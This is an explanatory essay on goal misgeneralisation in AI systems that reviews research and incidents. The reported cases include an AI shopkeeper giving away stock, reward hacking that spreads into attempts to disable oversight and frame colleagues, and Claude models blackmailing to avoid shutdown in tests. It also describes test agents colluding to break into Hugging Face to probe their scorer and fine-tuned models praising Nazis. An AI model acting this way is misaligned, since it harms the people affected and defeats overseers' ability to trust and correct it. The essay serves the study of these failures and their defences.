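| The model learns that a customer's claim is false before it replies | It looks for another reason to agree | It refuses | It may give way |

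None of these would be conclusive alone, because a firm enough instruction can hold back a model with the wrong goal without changing that goal.

### What later versions changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in a second phase. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock and could collect payment before ordering. It had to check prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Anthropic did not train a new model for the job, but the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks and opened branches in New York and London.

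Claudius also gained a manager, an AI agent named Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But when Claudius asked to be lenient with a customer, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite Cash, and gave more credit to the new procedures. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The trader would have much the same trouble if she asked another newcomer from her honest town to check her deals.

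Better prompts also helped curb the discounts. Shah and colleagues count changing a prompt as a form of tuning, so the improvement is weak evidence that Claude could have held its prices from the start, which would make the discounts a better example of goal misgeneralisation. The evidence is weak because the models and tools also changed, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals.

Some of the remaining failures were due to ignorance. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, but Cash cancelled the plan after an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Learning one fact was enough to correct the mistake, so we need not assume that either agent had the wrong goal. But Claudius was still easy to exploit for employees who tried, and at one point it announced that one of them had become the chief executive.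 Anthropic suspects that many of the problems still came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested both versions in their newsroom in late 2025. In Joanna Stern's account, the first version kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it. After nearly 70 journalists gained access, it gave away almost all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The second version, with Cash in charge, refused price cuts for a while but then made everything free too.

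Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested a different explanation for this collapse, that the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, had filled up, so it lost track of its goals and rules. That would make the collapse a capability failure. The first version's early firmness fits this explanation, but it also fits the possibility that 70 people put more pressure on the model than a handful did. It would help to test a fresh copy with a short history on the same requests. If it gave way just as easily, an overfull context window could not be the main cause.

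By June 2026, Andon Labs had AI agents running shops and cafés, with human employees doing the physical work. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested Vendo, one of the company's agents. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana and did not accept a forged authorisation. But when dozens of orders came in at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it had never made. It then bought everything in a rush the night before the event. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says that its agents do best with a single task and that humans could hardly run the vending machine much better.

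The muddled orders were clearly a capability failure. The refusals are encouraging, particularly the one involving the forgery, but they are weak evidence that Vendo would hold its prices, because the first Claudius also refused dangerous requests while handing out discounts. A better test would have customers with no improper aim plead for prices below cost, and compare Vendo's losses with those of a human shopkeeper facing the same customers.

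### Assistants that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulates a whole market in which AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. This allows more control than a real shop, where too many things change at once to isolate the cause of its losses. In the larger version, 100 customers deal with 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's AI agent searches for businesses, questions their agents, compares offers and pays.

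The benefit to a customer from a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, getting the right one is worth $20. An assistant that pays $8 for a suitable meal gives its customer a benefit of $12, and one that pays $14 gives a benefit of $6. If an assistant pays $14 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the customer is $14 worse off.

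GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit under ideal conditions, in which Bansal and colleagues gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched the request. The assistants did worse with an ordinary search tool, but the leading models still beat a method that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and didn't check for other features.

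However, all the models had a strong bias towards the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a seller as a better offer. Sellers can benefit from this without cheating. An assistant that accepts the first suitable offer saves time and loses little if every business makes a fair offer, but when sellers compete for its money, the same habit gives the advantage to whoever replies fastest, even with a poor deal.

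We can largely rule out unclear instructions here too, because Bansal and colleagues told each assistant to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price. Accepting an early offer that looks good enough may have been a proxy goal the models learned in earlier training. But they may also have been bad at keeping track of many offers. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not make better choices as a result.

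Bansal and colleagues suspect that several causes combine. More conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the context window and make it more likely that the first proposal to arrive is a bad one, which the assistant tends to accept. They also note that they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in these trials. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

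An experimenter could test whether the assistants can compare offers by collecting all the proposals first and showing them together in random order. An assistant that still chose badly would lack the skill. If the assistant chose well, the experimenter could return it to the ordinary market and tell it to wait for every reply before paying. If it then waited and chose well, it would have had the ability all along, and its earlier haste would look more like a goal learned elsewhere.

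## AI systems trained where cheating or competition pays

Developers sometimes train AI systems in settings that reward bad conduct, whether by design or by mistake. A system that keeps behaving badly in ordinary settings resembles the trader's son, who still hit people after he left the port. Some language models have gone further than he did, misbehaving in unrelated ways after their training rewarded one narrow kind of misconduct.

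### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* language models, meaning they trained finished models further on a fairly small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, which the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. After this training, the models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

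*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after training on the insecure code. The rate rose to 65% when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble a programming task. The misalignment therefore extended well beyond the training examples but was more common when prompts resembled them.

The original study had two control groups of models. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code. The other learned to write the same insecure code, but for users who said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the ordinary test questions. The insecure code alone therefore could not explain the misconduct, and it mattered whether the assistant was deceiving the user or doing what the user wanted.

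*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misbehaviour on prompts outside the subject of the training, the misbehaviour must also fall outside that subject, and it must not be caused by a loss of skill. A model that puts security flaws in every program it writes doesn't qualify. Neither does a model that gives bad medical advice because fine-tuning has damaged its knowledge of medicine, which would be a capability failure.

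Some models are much more susceptible than others, so the 20% figure for GPT-4o is a poor guide to other models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a more general test by 13.4. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce the effect in 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Only two, among the largest, became consistently misaligned. It also cites a study by Dickson in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned.

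### Cheating on coding tasks

Betley and colleagues chose examples of bad conduct and trained models to imitate them. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case, using the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses to train its own models. In such training, a model attempts a programming task and earns a reward if its work passes an automatic check. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that detects the test cases and returns the expected answers.

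Models that learned to cheat in this way also misbehaved elsewhere. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the scenarios that MacDiarmid and colleagues used as tests, both very different from cheating on a programming test. One checks whether a model will try to disable the systems that oversee it, and the other whether it will frame a human colleague to gain more power over a company's resources.

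MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training, which rewards responses that people prefer. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this removed the misalignment completely in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 30 out of 100 trials might still misbehave in 21.

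The safety training used chat-like prompts, and its benefits did not fully extend to other tasks. A developer who tested the models only in conversation would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed them.

### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues limited the spread by adding an instruction during training that told the model cheating was allowed. Misalignment in other settings then fell by 75% to 90%, even though the tests did not include the instruction. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

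People who lie all evening in a party game need not become liars, because the rules make lying part of playing properly. Likewise, a model that cheats with permission is following its instructions. We can use Bayes' rule to see how much difference this makes to what the cheating implies. Suppose that at the start, the odds that the assistant in the training examples is malicious rather than helpful are 1 to 1,000. A helpful assistant leaves a serious flaw in its code by mistake in one task out of 20, and a malicious one does so in every task. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds by 20, and after three examples they are

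(1/1,000) × 20³ = 8

or 8 to 1 in favour of malice. But if the user asks for flawed code, both assistants supply it every time. Each example multiplies the odds by 1, so they remain at 1 to 1,000 after any number of examples.

Training does not literally perform this calculation, and the model could learn more than two characters. "Helpful, except when writing code" fits the insecure examples as well as "malicious" does. The calculation therefore explains why permission should help, but not why the misconduct spreads without it. That spread requires the learner to have an inductive bias towards the broader explanation. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others that suggests such a bias. In that work, broad and narrow misalignment have separate representations inside a model, and fine-tuning arrives at the broad one by default.

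Permission can also hide misconduct instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. The model behaved well on ordinary questions. But when the researchers put the same questions inside a request for class materials, similar to the requests in training, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, including one that said women belonged in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no such answers. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*, because it appears only when a prompt contains a cue from the training. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

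A cue can trigger misconduct without permitting it. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. It later misbehaved under prompts that called it truthful or honest, though the original model did not. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Afterwards, some copies claimed to be Hitler even when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. The results varied greatly between copies, but these models seem to have linked the misconduct to prompts that looked like the training prompt, whatever those prompts meant.

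Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern after other attempts to make training safer. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of examples in which 20% were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of them when it had to write its answer inside a code template. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

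Adding good examples after the bad ones worked better than dilution. GPT-4o was first trained to write insecure code, then trained on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. With the code template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 22.3% after dilution and 0% for the original model.

Permission may have seemed to work so well for MacDiarmid and colleagues partly because they tested the models without repeating it, so their tests could have missed misconduct that depended on it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the training also made a difference, because the models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. To check whether learning from its own attempts matters, they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When they later repeated the instruction, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were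 misaligned if it had learned from another model's wrong answers, compared with 11.6% if it had learned from its own. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training examples cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

How well permission works may also depend on the kind of misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues think permission breaks a link between cheating and other bad behaviour that the model learned earlier from ordinary text. Dubiński and colleagues add that a stronger link should be harder to break. The link may be weak for gaming a programming test, since people disapprove of it but don't usually expect someone who does it to share Hitler's opinions. None of these experiments used full reinforcement learning, so they don't establish how much hidden misconduct remains in models that companies train with permission to cheat.

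### A bad character or several bad habits?

One explanation of the spread is that the model learns a general character from narrow training. Its original training text taught it what many kinds of people are like. Fine-tuning on insecure code then makes it behave like someone who would secretly sabotage a program, and such a person might well give harmful medical advice too. The alternative is that the model learns several separate habits, each tied to some feature of its training, such as a code template, and liable to appear wherever that feature does.

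Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, favour the explanation based on character. They fine-tuned copies of two small models on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Some copies learned from answers that expressed an evil character, and others from answers that were simply wrong. The evil answers produced far more misalignment than the wrong ones, which produced almost none. The copies trained on evil answers became misaligned but did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, while those trained on wrong answers did worse.

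The comparison is less informative about the original puzzle. A model trained to be openly malicious about cars only has to stay malicious when the subject changes, which is a much smaller change than going from writing insecure code to praising Nazis. Su and colleagues also counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so they did not count advice that was dangerous merely because it was mistaken. Their result for wrong answers may not hold generally, since Tagade and colleagues produced misalignment by training larger models on bad medical advice.

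Tagade and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning destabilised the assistant's usual character instead of giving it a coherent bad one. They asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. A model with a stable identity should name itself or its developer and give much the same answer each time, but most of the misaligned models gave many different answers and often got their name or developer wrong. They also showed each model two summaries of a news article and asked which one it had written. After the harmful fine-tuning, nearly all the models did little better than guessing.

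Further experiments support a link between misalignment and what a model has learned about itself. Training models to pick summaries at random as their own, which taught them nothing true about their own writing, made the effects of harmful fine-tuning worse. Training GPT-4.1 on a misaligned model's statements about itself made it at least as misaligned as training it on the original harmful examples did.

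But the theory only partly fits the best-known case, training on insecure code. After that training, GPT-4.1 still described itself consistently unless the researchers told it to reply in the form of a Python string. Training a misaligned GPT-4.1 to recognise its own summaries helped about as much as training it on general knowledge questions. The model averaged 0.49 across four measures after harmful fine-tuning, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, and either kind of training lowered this to between 0.05 and 0.08. Self-recognition training had a clearer advantage when it came before the harmful fine-tuning, where it was the only method that improved GPT-4.1 on all four measures.

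*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares models on eight kinds of misbehaviour. Some models misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate but differed substantially in which kinds they showed. This is evidence that fine-tuning teaches separate habits. If it activated a single bad character, we might expect more uniform results, though different models may have learned different versions of that character.

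The most plausible explanation for the fish recipe results combines the two accounts: fine-tuning attached a broad character to particular cues. The model misbehaved only when a question mentioned fish or the sea, as we would expect of a habit tied to a cue. But it then gave bad advice about earning money in the maritime industry, which has little to do with poisoning a dish. Similarly, a man may be ruthless throughout his business but gentle with everyone at home.

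### When the reward is at fault

A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if training rewarded the right behaviour. The models that cheated on programming tasks were rewarded for it, so their cheating came from reward misspecification. Their willingness to disable oversight is harder to classify because training never rewarded it. The models generalised it from the cheating that was rewarded, and a developer could have prevented it by correcting either the reward or what the models inferred from it.

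Misgeneralisation is clearest when the conduct in training was acceptable. An assistant is right to write flawed code when a teacher asks for it, yet GPT-4.1, after training on such examples, misbehaved when a prompt resembled the teacher's request. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences raised its average score from 0.03 to 0.49. Those preferences are harmless, so the fault in that case lay mainly in how the model generalised from its examples.

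Competition for an audience is closer to pure misspecification. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The model then trained on the version most of them preferred. In one of two training methods, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

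The table gives the results for that method. The win rates are from contests between the trained model and its original version, so 50% would mean no improvement. The other figures are the percentages of messages that GPT-4o judged to have each fault, before and after training.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresented the product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
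| **Elections:** win rate | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| **Social media:** win rate | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Disinformation | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Encouraged unsafe behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Nine of the ten faults became more common. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, and social media was also where Qwen gained most with its audience. In one example from El and Zou, a trained model's post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of the reported 78. But most of the faults remained rare, so the percentage increases can make them sound more alarming than they are. Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose by 40%, from about 9 pitches in 1,000 to about 13. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures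 come from different training methods.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the product descriptions, so an invented detail could win them over as easily as a true one. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Real people may respond similarly, since human judges preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

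On social media, Llama's disinformation fell while its win rate rose, so a model can win more readers without lying more. El and Zou did not test whether a model that had learned to mislead customers became dishonest in other work. They call the result emergent misalignment in their subtitle, but it does not meet the stricter definition, because the faults appeared in the kinds of task the models had trained on.

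### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned about why the agents did it.

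In the test, each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, began to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

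The agents had soon found a way to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would examine records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked and hoped to find something useful at Hugging Face. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the data and passed.

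METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of recruitment. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and this seemed to be the main motive for around 60. About 30 seemed to be looking mainly for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts.

The agents probably knew that the attack broke the rules. Their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and one agent noted that "The user only authorizes target server". METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. A few agents had ethical doubts, and at least one refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board joined in. They also showed considerable skill, so this was not a capability failure.

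These systems behave more as if their goal were "get the scorer to pass me" than "do the task within the rules". The two goals lead to much the same behaviour when the task is possible and the scorer is accurate. The behaviour differs when the task is impossible, because an agent can then satisfy the scorer only by cheating.

A desire to pass does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances to collect information for the others. Some of these agents had little to lose because they already expected to fail, but agents also worked on problems that could help only their peers. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If so, cooperation that was useful in ordinary teamwork may have carried over to agents that were cheating together. METR did not investigate this possibility.

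The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, though about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The figures for motives are therefore rough, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

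The incident is also weak evidence of emergent misalignment. The agents had been assigned to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block this. Attacking a real company seriously breached their instructions, but it was much closer to their task than praising Nazis is to writing insecure code. METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

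It also did not examine how training had produced this behaviour. If earlier tests had passed agents that cheated on impossible tasks, the attack was an extreme result of reward misspecification. If OpenAI had rewarded only honest solutions, but the agents had learned to care more about getting a passing score than about doing the task, it was goal misgeneralisation. To find out, someone would have to check the training records to see which attempts earned a reward.

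## What can correct a misgeneralised goal

AI developers can act to correct a misgeneralised goal during training, or when the system meets an unfamiliar situation, or after it has started to go wrong. The trader had similar chances. If somebody had cheated her once or twice in her youth, she might have learned when not to deal on trust. When she reached the port, she could have noticed how different it was from home and asked an innkeeper which merchants were honest. Otherwise, she could only learn from her losses.

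### Putting rare situations into training

Variety in training helps only if it includes situations where the intended goal and the misgeneralised one lead to different behaviour. The CoinRun agents could have practised on any number of levels and still learned just to go right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

The distinguishing situations do not have to cover everything the agent will meet later. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level, probably because finding it within that last stretch had already required them to recognise it.

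Putting the coin in random places in 2% of levels had already made a large difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried much smaller shares, using three simple maze games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left-hand corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of the keys and chests game, usually with 3 keys and 10 chests but occasionally with 10 keys and 3 chests. Distinguishing levels made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training levels, and the researchers then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

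They compared two approaches to training. *Domain randomisation*, the standard approach, draws levels at random from a fixed mix. Regret-based training adds an adversary, a program that stores the levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score and makes the agent practise them. A simple adversary can only replay levels drawn from the mix, while a more advanced one also edits stored levels to make similar ones.

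With domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy in the corner game and the keys game unless about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced adversary, when given the best possible score for every level, worked well in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

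That last result depended on a program that solved each maze exactly. Nobody can write such a program for running a shop, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a more practical estimate, which treated the agent's best score so far on a level as the best possible. With this estimate, the advanced adversary did worse than domain randomisation in the keys game. Suppose the agent could open three chests on a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The adversary then neglects the level because the agent has never done better on it.

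When the training mix contained no levels that distinguished the intended goal from the misgeneralised one, regret-based training failed unless the adversary could create such levels through its edits. Even then, as with the regret theorems, someone has to reward the right behaviour in those levels.

Airlines use the same idea when they make pilots practise engine failures in a simulator far more often than engines fail in flight. For social values, the nearest human evidence is *Habits of Virtue*, in which people gave less to strangers after a few games against defectors. Experience of cheats can evidently change how people behave, but here the change affected strangers who had cheated nobody. To become a prudent trader, a child needs to meet both honest and dishonest partners and have some way to tell them apart.

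### What a model reads first

A language model will meet more situations than anyone can list, unlike an agent in a maze game, where the designers can list the places the cheese might be. Another approach is to change what the model predicts an AI will do when its later training gives no guidance.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. One version trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well in them for the other.

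The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, each a choice between two actions in an imagined situation. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated values or to its own. The researchers had generated the artificial documents to match 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of bad choices before any training to behave as an assistant.

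| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the better test, because the models had not read documents written to match them. On these questions, the good examples still had a large effect and the bad ones had none. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI. The researchers suggest that a model that has seen no examples of an AI facing such decisions may not know why the harmful choice is wrong. Their good documents often described an AI that considered the harmful action and explained why it would not take it.

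The effect survived later training. After all four models had the same assistant training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Developers can also add the documents to a model that has already had most of its basic training. In tests without that prompt, models made bad choices 15.2% of the time after assistant training if the documents were added only in the last 1% of basic training, and 13.2% if they were included throughout.

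Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. A more serious concern is that the models may not act as they answered, since choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task with incentives to misbehave. The good documents also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment. Telling models during training that the bad behaviour is allowed remains one of the better defences against it.

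Parents who read their children stories about honest people are trying something similar. But none of the human studies described so far varied the stories people heard. The diplomats from honest countries had grown up with both honest officials and stories about honest heroes, so we can't separate the effects of the two.

### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to change what its models learn from examples of good conduct. The work began with a failure in fictional tests where Claude models could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. In one test, Claude learns from emails that the man about to replace it is having an affair. Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

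Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the tests Claude used tools and acted on its own. They think it fell back on what it had read about AI, including science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a test gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, the training had rewarded good behaviour but covered too few situations, as in goal misgeneralisation.

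They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, commit sabotage or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training examples | Amount of text, in millions of tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar tests | 30 | 15% |
| An AI resists and explains its values | about 30 | about 3% |
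| More examples of the same kind | about 85 | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect when the AI in them gave little thought to ethics. To produce better explanations, the researchers told the model writing the examples to think about matters such as honesty and human oversight, then deleted that instruction before training. The new examples worked better, and since the AI took the right action in both sets, its choice of action can't explain the improvement.

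In the advice examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and Claude helps the user think it through. Claude has no tools and faces no threat, so the examples are out of distribution for the tests. They still worked as well as the largest set of close imitations of the tests, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did better than the others on a broader assessment of its conduct.

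The result depended a lot on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote every answer to bring it closer to its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the judgement in the answers as well as the explanations, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the explanations.

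In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that a model can learn about a set of values without fully adopting it.

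Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5, because its training included situations much like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that teaching a model reasons would not stop it from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. All these results come from the company that makes the models, and nobody yet knows how well the methods work elsewhere.

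A reason covers more cases than a rule. Someone who has learned only "do not blackmail" may see nothing wrong with starting a false rumour, while someone who understands why blackmail is wrong will probably avoid both. But the reason has to remain true in the new environment. If the trader's parents taught her to keep promises because it brings in customers, that reason doesn't apply in a port she will never visit again. *Habits of Virtue* gives this worry some support, since its more reflective participants apparently dropped the habit of cooperating once it stopped paying. The parallel is loose, though, because nobody had taught them reasons to cooperate.

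### Noticing that something has changed

No training can settle every question in advance. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on clear worktops and then finds a vase in its way. Its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant. Plaut therefore wants AI systems to recognise when they are in unfamiliar territory, then ask for help or do something safe.

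Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved the agents' results, but deciding when to ask was difficult. Agents using methods based on their internal state asked only after they had made a mistake, and further investigation suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all.

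We can see why that is fatal. Let *h*(*x*) be the agent's internal state when it sees level *x*, and let *x′* be the same level with the coin moved. If *h* leaves out the coin, then *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x′*), and any alarm *f* that depends only on the internal state gives

*f*(*h*(*x*)) = *f*(*h*(*x′*))

Even a sophisticated alarm responds the same way to both levels, because training never required the agent to represent the coin separately. Going right always led to it. The process that produced the wrong goal also left the agent without the information it needed to notice the problem.

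An alarm that looks at the picture itself avoids this limitation, but a coin is a small part of the picture. Plaut describes a later version of the experiment by Czempin and others, in which the supervisor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks. If the agent alone averages *N* points and the supervisor averages *M*, asking at random at the start of a share *p* of levels gives

average score = (1 − *p*)*N* + *pM*

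A method for detecting unfamiliar situations is useful only if it beats asking for help at random, given the same amount of help. Several sophisticated methods did not. One of the two best methods asked for help when the agent had no strongly preferred action. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the agent was more likely to get help the longer it went without finishing. Plaut points out that asking at random works only because running past the coin does no harm. If pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous, help might come too late.

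Detection is easier when the whole scene looks different. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) examined agents that controlled simulated bodies using camera images. It scored how similar two kinds of scene looked to the system, with 1 meaning that they looked the same. Familiar and altered scenes scored at most 0.5, while different kinds of alteration scored 0.95 to 0.99 against each other. The system could therefore readily detect a change but could hardly tell what had changed, which is a reason to ask for help instead of guessing at a new strategy.

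False alarms waste the time of whoever answers them. *INSIGHT* (2025) studied when robots should ask for help. The better of its two trained detectors caught 78% of the cases in which help was needed, and 80% of its requests were justified. A method based on the robot model's uncertainty caught 82%, but only 32% of its requests were justified. These tests used situations similar to those in training, where detection should be easiest.

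Simple instructions can sometimes make language models more cautious. Plaut and his colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tool-use tasks and scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models when they should abandon a task raised average safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that the instructions may have worked by reminding the models about safety in general, because the study didn't test such a reminder without the option to quit.

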